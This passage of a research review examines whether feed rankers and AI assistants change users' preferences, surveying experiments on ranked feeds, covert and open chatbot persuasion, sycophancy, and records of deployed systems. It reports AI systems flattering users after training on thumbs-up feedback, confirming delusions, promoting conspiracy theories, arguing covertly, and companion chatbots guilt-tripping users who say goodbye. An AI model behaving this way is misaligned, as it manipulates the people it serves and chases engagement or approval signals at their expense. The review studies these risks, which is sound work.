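Two other studies altered the feeds people already used. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. The researchers moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. According to Northeastern University, they didn't remove any. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler.

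Stray and colleagues tested for such effects over a longer period and on more than one platform. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Each participant kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives. Some of these favoured posts that were compassionate or well reasoned, or that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. One added news from a politically varied set of sources.

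On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, which is roughly how much it has grown every two and a half years, on average, in the United States. Only two rankings had statistically significant effects individually, the one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting hostile ones. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

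Both studies measured feelings towards political groups, so they don't show whether people developed a taste for calmer posts or would have chosen such posts from a neutral list. Stray and colleagues did record what participants viewed and clicked, but the clicks came from feeds that the researchers had altered, so this evidence has the same problem as the choices on Liu and colleagues' video site.

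### Why the results differ

Length of exposure may explain why 23 minutes of videos had so little effect, but it can't explain all the differences between the results, since ten days of reordering posts changed people's feelings and seven weeks without X's algorithm changed nothing measurable. What the researchers changed also matters. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, and then measured that dislike. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see, and some of the effects may cancel out.

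Some outcomes are also harder to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarization are too fixed to change much in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current war or criminal investigation are more flexible. If they had measured only partisanship and affective polarization, they would have found no political effect from X's algorithm in either direction.

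The chronological feed is also a questionable baseline. People chose to follow the accounts in it partly because an algorithm once showed them those accounts, so comparing the two feeds can miss the algorithm's past effects. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook did find political effects, including reduced polarization in 2018. This fits their explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts that people follow. But it removes everything else about Facebook too, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of its algorithm.

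Finally, these experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals, while a platform that changes its algorithm changes everyone's feed. If hostile posts stopped spreading, politicians and other frequent posters might write fewer of them, and their followers would then see calmer feeds however the posts were ranked. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to add to the effects they measured, but they couldn't test this because most of the people whose posts their participants saw were outside the experiment. They also consider their measured effects underestimates because the extension didn't work in mobile apps.

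*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to study the effect on a whole network. In it, a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated because users divide their attention more evenly among the accounts they already follow. The paper contrasts this with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which found no effect on polarization, and argues that the change is visible only when one looks at the whole system. But the two results concern different things, since attention can spread more evenly across a network without anyone changing their mind.

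### Why an effect doesn't reveal an incentive

The experiments support one assumption of the theory, that changing what people see can change them, at least in their judgments and political opinions. They provide much less evidence about whether a system benefits from changing people. Piccardi and colleagues chose their rankings to study hostility, so no algorithm was changing people's hostility to raise a score. X's algorithm presumably was designed to raise a score, and switching it on increased both engagement and conservative opinions. But people might have used X more because the posts suited them better, and the change in their opinions might have been a side effect that didn't benefit the platform. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects could depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

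A platform's feed may not maximize engagement. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if those platforms had already optimized for it, but increased time on X by about 20 seconds a day. X's normal ranking apparently didn't maximize time spent, at least on desktop computers, so theorems about optimal policies don't directly explain what it does.

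In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The feed experiments don't measure this either, because they track attitudes and behaviour, while the theory concerns the preferences a system serves. A better test would change only the system's objective and measure users' tastes separately from the feed.

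Such an experiment could take place on a music service, where the stakes are low. Users who had agreed to take part would be randomly assigned to one of four recommenders with the same catalogue:

- One picks songs at random. Carroll and colleagues use this in their simulations to approximate how people would change without a recommender.
- One maximizes the chance that the user plays the next song to the end.
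- One maximizes the number of songs that the user plays over two months.
- One also counts two months of plays, but estimates how many the user would have played if their tastes had stayed as they were at the start. It therefore gains nothing by changing those tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering using an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. The last recommender is a practical version of that world. It would need a good model of each user's original tastes, and errors in that model could produce differences unrelated to influence.

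Every week, all users would also choose from the same random selection of songs. Because everyone would have the same options, different choices would point to a change in the users. The researchers would ask which artists people already knew, to help separate new tastes from new discoveries. They would keep offering these selections for some weeks after the recommenders stopped, to see whether any change lasted. They would also have to track who left, to avoid mistaking a change in the audience, like the one on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, for a change in taste.

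This design would test the three claims separately. If people who had used one of the trained recommenders chose differently from those who had heard random songs, the recommender had changed them. To test whether that change raises the system's score, the researchers could then give everyone the same ordinary recommender. If users with the new tastes played more songs than comparable users without them, changing people raised the score, so there was an incentive to do it. If the third recommender moved people towards those tastes more than the fourth did, it had learned to act on that incentive. The second recommender would show how much people change when the system plans only one song ahead.

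The experiment would have to be large if the effects are as small as those in the feed studies. With an ordinary significance test and one measurement per person, it would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.12, like the largest shifts in opinion on X, it would need about 1,100 per group. It would need fewer people if it also measured their tastes beforehand, and more if it assigned whole groups of friends to the same recommender to capture effects that spread between people.

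Academics could attempt a smaller version without a commercial platform's help. MovieLens already gives researchers a recommender that they control, and in *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a long-running experiment there to separate the ways recommendations affect what people watch. Testing for manipulation needs more care, because one of the recommenders might learn to manipulate people. Even if it only recommended music, the researchers would need to monitor its effects on people and be ready to switch it off.

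## Experiments on whether AI assistants change people

A feed can only select what people see, but a chat assistant can argue with them, answer their objections and bring a subject up again the next day. Many experiments have tested how much this changes people. In most of them, each participant has one conversation with a model that was told to persuade them about a subject the researchers chose. These experiments measure how changeable people are, but they don't show whether a model trained on users' approval would try to change anyone, or how often it would have the opportunity.

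### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation that was openly persuasive

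The one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, which moved them by 0.034. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points.

If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Taking people's earlier attitudes into account narrows that margin, but an effect as small as 0.034 would still be hard to tell from zero.

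An average like this depends on persuasive power (how far a conversation about the topic moves someone) and opportunity (how often such a conversation happens). If covert argument were as powerful as the open conversation, an average of 0.034 would suggest that about one participant in eleven had the equivalent of that conversation. If everyone met the covert arguments, the arguments must have been very weak. Kalla stresses opportunity, arguing that chatbots can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the risk to democracy.

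### How far a willing listener moves

When people do talk with an AI, the effects can be large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest set of experiments, led by Kobi Hackenburg. In these experiments, 76,977 people rated their attitude toward one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models or read a message it had written, and then rated their attitude again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its rhetorical strategy, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

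Another team tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland, and of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalizing psychedelics. Americans may have moved less on the presidential candidates because they had presumably already heard a lot about them.

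*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven recent models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, matched AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems still won. The AI systems kept their advantage after the experts had trained against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have said at key moments. But coached experts could tie with an AI limited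 to human typing speed and human-length messages. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed or that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion.

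### Whether hiding the attempt makes it weaker

Kalla's two treatments differ in openness as well as in how much people discussed the policy. Perhaps covert argument is simply a weak way to persuade. Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that openness makes little difference by itself. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with a model under different instructions:

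| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| The model gave relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model kept its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them | 9.1 |

None of these versions was detectably less persuasive than the standard one, in which the model had ordinary instructions to persuade. So an assistant may change someone's beliefs roughly as much by answering a question as by trying to persuade them. If its facts are correct, few people would call this manipulation, though it is still influence.

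The short replies also make it less clear that AI persuades by sheer quantity. They cut the model's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without reducing the effect. But the shorter conversations still contained about 18 factual claims each, compared with 26 in the standard version, and 18 may be enough to persuade people.

Hidden influence can also work well when people can't avoid the topic. Jakesch and colleagues, and later Williams-Ceci and colleagues, studied people who wrote about a contested issue with an assistant that favoured one side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarizes the results. Both the participants' text and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned toward the assistant's side. Most participants didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. The interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions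 did when shown as static text. One possible reason is that people partly infer their views from what they have just written.

Warnings do help in some other settings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning before the conversation reduced the persuasive effect by about 46%. This result comes from two studies with a total of 3,208 participants, who each had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their minds. Someone in an argument can use a warning to decide what to doubt, which is harder for someone accepting a writing assistant's suggestions half a sentence at a time.

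These studies covered different topics and used different models, so they don't settle why Kalla's covert chatbot had so little effect, but they make it less likely that secrecy was the reason. Every participant in the writing studies spent the session on the disputed issue, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for someone to mention economic policy.

### How often the opportunity arises

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a persuasive message from accepting it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because participants have agreed to read or listen. To estimate persuasion outside such experiments, the researchers surveyed 12 academics and campaign practitioners. They told respondents about a video that had changed support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points right after viewing, and asked how much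 of that effect would remain a day later if the video had run as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. If the answer were 10%, the real-world effect would be 1.6 points.

A chatbot faces an extra obstacle because somebody has to start the conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. If each of those 73 had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as people did in Kalla's open conversation, the average for all 8,000 would have moved by about 0.003 standard deviations.

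Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026) similarly warns in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence in practice.

This reassurance applies best to subjects that people seldom raise with a chatbot, but users do raise their health, money, work and relationships. Cheng (2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well, brings up dinner every day, so an assistant that gains from soothing her worries doesn't need to steer the conversation towards them. Kalla's result is therefore good evidence about an outsider who wants to use a chatbot to spread an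 opinion, but weaker evidence about a system that gains by changing how people feel about subjects they already discuss with it.

### Which changes in belief last

The effect of a single conversation fades, but some of it can last for weeks. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift in the voter study remained when researchers contacted participants again weeks later. If the effect of Kalla's open conversation faded at the same rate, about 0.12 standard deviations would remain, more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. So fading probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two treatments.

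Rahman and colleagues cite other lasting effects. Extended conversations with language models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, five-minute chats with a model instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats did not.

A belief that lasts can still be changed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI model discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about it. The model argued either for or against the theory. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

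The effect of the correction helps show whether the conversation changed people's beliefs or their preferences. Someone who gives up a false belief after a correction still wanted the truth, just as the traveller with no hotel room still wanted a room. If the conversation had made people stop caring whether the theory was true, a correction would have had much less effect. The experiment is therefore evidence that the deception worked, and some evidence that it left people's concern for accuracy intact.

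### Values that shifted for one task

Rahman and colleagues looked for changes in values, which are closer to preferences. Unlike in most of the other studies, nobody told the models to persuade. The preregistered study tested 200 American adults in a single session of about half an hour.

Participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time, in which personal interests conflicted with obligations to other people. In one, somebody had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner was happy. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and then answered 19 questions about their own values.

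The groups differed only in how they approached the second dilemma. Fifty participants each talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or promote any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody had help with the third dilemma.

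The researchers calculated how much more weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, people who had talked with a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The answers ran from 1 to 6. The shift was similar for all three chatbots. After the third dilemma, differences from the comparison group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

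The main change was in the weight people gave to their own success and status. Their raw ratings of care for others hardly fell. Scores for those values dropped mostly because the measure compares each value with a person's average, and people's ratings of other values rose. The participants' advice also contained words and ideas from their own conversations, and it resembled those conversations more than it resembled another person's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma.

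Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active during a judgment from a person's longer-term hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years. Their result concerns the values active during a judgment. If someone's priorities return to where they were by the next task, the person hasn't acquired new preferences in a sense that would help a system that plans over a long period. But a temporary shift could still matter if the person decides about the job before the shift fades.

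With 50 people per group, the study could have missed a smaller effect that lasted. The conversations took several minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain part of the shift. Participants were advising strangers and might respond differently if their own job or family were at stake.

Changes in values can last longer. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise without a chatbot that still had detectable effects on reported values four weeks later. Unlike their thinking partner, that exercise was designed to change values.

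### Choices can change without beliefs

An assistant can also change what people do while leaving their beliefs about the world mostly unchanged. For *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed roughly 4,000 Americans about inflation in July 2026. They told one group what inflation had been, gave a second group up to five minutes with an AI assistant, gave a third group both, and gave the rest neither.

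Participants mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. This changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and grasp of economic concepts hardly changed. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what is going to happen without knowing what to do about it.

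The people who cut back may have wanted the same things as before, such as a secure income and enough savings, and learned a new way to pursue them. A log of their purchases would show a clear change after the conversation, which would be easy to mistake for a change in taste.

In the last study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children. The AI systems were nearly three times as effective. The donations cost people real money, which makes them stronger evidence than a moved slider on a survey. But the same caution applies, because a donor may have cared about children all along and needed only a request or a good reason to give.

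### Relying on the assistant

People can also come to depend on an assistant's judgment without changing what they want. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers chose difficult questions that the AI got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

When AI advice was available, participants almost stopped saying that they didn't know, whether they asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalizing mistakes made them more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

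Because the advice was always wrong, people lost more accuracy in these experiments than they would with a good assistant. The rise in confidence matters more for training on approval. If wrong answers make people more confident, users may reward those answers, as evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' study of feedback training.

People can reject an AI's advice and still be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which advice that contradicted their judgment lowered their confidence when it was presented as coming from an AI. Confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. Recording only their final answers would not have revealed this effect.

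Dependence probably takes more than one session to develop. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews controlled trials that lasted three to twelve weeks. One four-week trial studied psychological dependence on models that sought a relationship with the user, and another measured loneliness and contact with other people. A three-week trial tested how a sycophantic assistant affected users' views of their own relationships. Mitchell and colleagues warn that participants drop out of such trials, and that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are recording their conversations. Most of these outcomes concern attachment and well-being, so the trials provide little evidence about whether people's tastes or values changed.

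### Whether people approve of what changes them

For an assistant trained on ratings, it matters whether people give high ratings to the conversations that change them. Studies of sycophancy come closest to testing this. Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as a misunderstanding with a friend or former partner, with an AI that either affirmed their side or didn't. According to a radio report on the study, people who talked to the affirming AI were 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologize, repair the situation or change their behaviour (WRVO, 2026). They also became less empathetic but still preferred the agreeable AI (Stanford University, 2026).

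These participants changed how they judged a quarrel and what they intended to do about it. Some may also have come to care less about the other person, but being surer that they're right is enough to explain why someone wouldn't apologize.

Agreement doesn't always strengthen a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that used GPT-4 to try to strengthen or weaken the political views of 1,968 people. Only the attempts to weaken them worked. This may be because people have already heard most of the arguments for their own political side. Agreement may have more effect on a recent argument with a friend, if no one else has told them who was right.

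Costello and colleagues also found that participants gave the more harmful conversations higher ratings. They rated the model that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they trusted AI more afterwards. If a developer had used those ratings as a reward, training would have favoured promoting the theory.

In both studies, though, people may simply have enjoyed the conversation more. That would reward a model for agreeing with users or telling them an exciting story, whether or not the users changed. An influence incentive of the kind in Carroll and colleagues' theorem also requires that people who have changed give higher ratings afterwards. Neither experiment followed participants into later conversations to test this.

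Other results suggest that approval and influence can be unrelated. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the chatbot didn't significantly predict how far their values had moved. In the study by Teng and colleagues, participants found the chatbot that shifted their moral judgments about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Training on those ratings would have done little to favour either chatbot's behaviour, even though only one of them changed people's judgments for two weeks.

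## What records of deployed systems show

Companies have published a fair amount about what their systems maximize, but very little about what happens to users. Judging whether the systems have learned to change people requires both kinds of information.

### Recommenders that count more than the next click

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues believed that most deployed recommenders were myopic, but there were exceptions well before then. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube. The site's existing recommender ranked videos by their predicted immediate engagement. The experimental version ranked them by the user's predicted total engagement over a period of days, given that user's history.

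Facebook went further and replaced an existing system with one that uses reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the change. The older system predicted how likely someone was to click on a notification or interact because of it, which missed any benefit that came much later. The new system estimates the long-run reward from sending a notification and from not sending it, and sends it if sending is better by a large enough margin. Activity on Facebook adds to the reward and each notification sent subtracts from it, which keeps the volume down. The paper reports a "significant improvement" in activity but gives no figure. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data and improved daily, weekly and monthly measures.

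Facebook's engineers also had a tool to check whether a problem suited reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the situation that the system's actions affect and that predicts reward. If there is no such feature, planning ahead has no benefit. This test is close to Everitt and colleagues' condition for an instrumental control incentive, so when a problem passes, a system can increase its reward by influencing the feature. But the feature need not be anything like a preference, and could be how many notifications the person has already received that day.

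In a live test, Facebook's new notification system did no better than the old one at first, but it did better as it retrained every day on data from its own users. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to better training data, since a system learns poorly about actions that its predecessor rarely took. But users might also have got into the habit of responding to notifications, which could have produced the same results. Facebook could have tested this by giving the finished system to people who hadn't used it before. If it had scored as well with them as with people who had used it for weeks, habit wouldn't explain the improvement.

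Later recommenders are also trained for more than the next click. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to keep people on a short-video app. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on the total reward from a session, with later steps counting for less. This recommender learns only from records of an earlier system's choices, because it can't experiment on users during training. Training gives extra weight to choices that the new recommender would make more often than the earlier system did.

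Learning from an earlier system's records limits what a recommender can discover. Suppose changing someone's taste takes ten particular recommendations in a row, and the earlier system would have made each of them one time in ten. The full sequence would appear once in ten billion attempts. A recommender that learns this way is more likely to find ways to influence people quickly, or to develop a longer plan over many rounds of retraining.

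### Chatbots that aim for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, openly states that the goal is engagement. The company measured how regularly people used the chatbots and, among those who used them, how much. It compared each new version with the current one in a week-long test on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

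In training, the model writes the next message in an existing conversation, and a reward model based mainly on annotators' judgments of which replies are more engaging scores only that message. But Meta then evaluates the new version by a week of user behaviour and trains the next version partly on the conversations that follow. A version that made its users fonder of chatting would do well in that test, even though its training rewarded only single replies. Population-based training had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. But there were only eight releases in about nine months, so this selection between versions is much weaker than the training.

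The Meta researchers who trained an assistant to earn "Love" reactions chose that signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. But users often give a "Love" reaction at the end of a friendly conversation, so the most strongly trained version learned to end conversations. It used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The researchers suggest training directly on retention in future, but warn that such long-term outcomes are hard to predict from a single reply.

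### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

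OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the later account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the shift toward it. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs data, so this explanation remains the company's best guess.

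It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. According to the earlier account, OpenAI already used such feedback to teach its models. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the later account to mean that the company had never before added this feedback as an extra reward. In comments quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe calls it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just started using as a reward signal in training, so any preference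 for flattery in those ratings would affect both the training and the trial.

The episode is good evidence that rewarding a widely used assistant for approval can push it towards flattery, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. OpenAI published nothing about what users wanted before and after the update, and it began withdrawing the update only about three days after fully releasing it. People who enjoyed the flattery may already have liked being flattered.

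OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, as a longer horizon discourages clickbait in Carroll and colleagues' example. But it could also reward an assistant for changing what satisfies people.

### Signs of influence in real conversations

The largest study of how AI assistants affect their users comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A single conversation seldom reveals someone's values, so the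 researchers mainly counted conversations that could disempower the user. They also looked for signs that users had been disempowered, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgments | None found |
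| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

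Users who developed distorted beliefs had usually asked the assistant to confirm something they already suspected. It did so emphatically, and they built on its answer. Some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Other users sent messages that the assistant had written for them, regretted it, and told the assistant things like "it wasn't me".

Regret is a poor way to detect changed preferences, because someone whose values had changed would have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues found no signs of distorted value judgments, but they warn that this does not mean none occurred.

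The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values, which would be expected if those cases were often identified by users' regret.

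These ratings create an incentive only if training rewards the answers that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. Selecting from more answers made little difference to how often the selected answer was disempowering. So this reward model neither strongly encouraged such answers, as users' raw ratings might have, nor discouraged them.

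Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Several users had started with practical tasks and ended up with a companion without intending to. This is closer to a new preference than anything in Anthropic's own results. But people who never became attached to a chatbot have little reason to post there, and those who did become attached may already have been lonely.

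### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a useful moment to study because the user has just said what they want. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply manipulated the user emotionally, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving.

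PolyBuzz had the highest share of replies classed as manipulative, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no replies classed as manipulative.

The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults, who had each chatted with a bot for 15 minutes. After saying goodbye, participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

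| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered it | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |

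De Freitas and colleagues trace the extra engagement to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that counted only messages would still record higher engagement. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so they may reduce engagement in the long run.

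The audit doesn't show why the apps behave this way. Developers may have written the behaviour into the chatbots' instructions, training on engagement may have favoured it, or the models may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish shows that an app's purpose matters, but one app is weak evidence for that. Meta's assistant learned the opposite habit of saying goodbye too often, from a reward its developers had chosen partly because it was linked to continued use, so a company's interest in engagement doesn't reliably predict what its system learns.

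### What usage records leave out

People choose which systems to use and when to stop using them. Suppose a chat app starts with 1,000 users, 200 of whom want romantic role play. If all 200 stay and three quarters of the others leave, half of the remaining 400 users will want romantic role play, although nobody's tastes have changed. Following the same people over time would avoid mistaking this for a change in tastes, but any change in their tastes might have happened without the app.

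Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone changed from one month to the next. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether newer models, a different mix of people giving ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in the assistant caused the rise.

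Companies are better placed than outside researchers to detect changes in preferences because they routinely assign users to different versions at random, which gives them a comparison group. Meta has run week-long tests of this kind, but the published results are mostly about engagement, which can rise whether or not users' preferences change.

### Whether any deployed system has learned to change preferences

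None of these records shows that a deployed system learned to change people's preferences because its objective rewarded doing so. Showing this would require evidence that users came to want something different, that this change raised the system's score, and that training favoured the behaviour for that reason. OpenAI's and Meta's accounts link training to flattery and premature goodbyes, but they don't show that users' preferences changed. Anthropic's study found signs that people had adopted false beliefs or acted against their values, but it didn't trace the assistant's behaviour to a reward for changing people.

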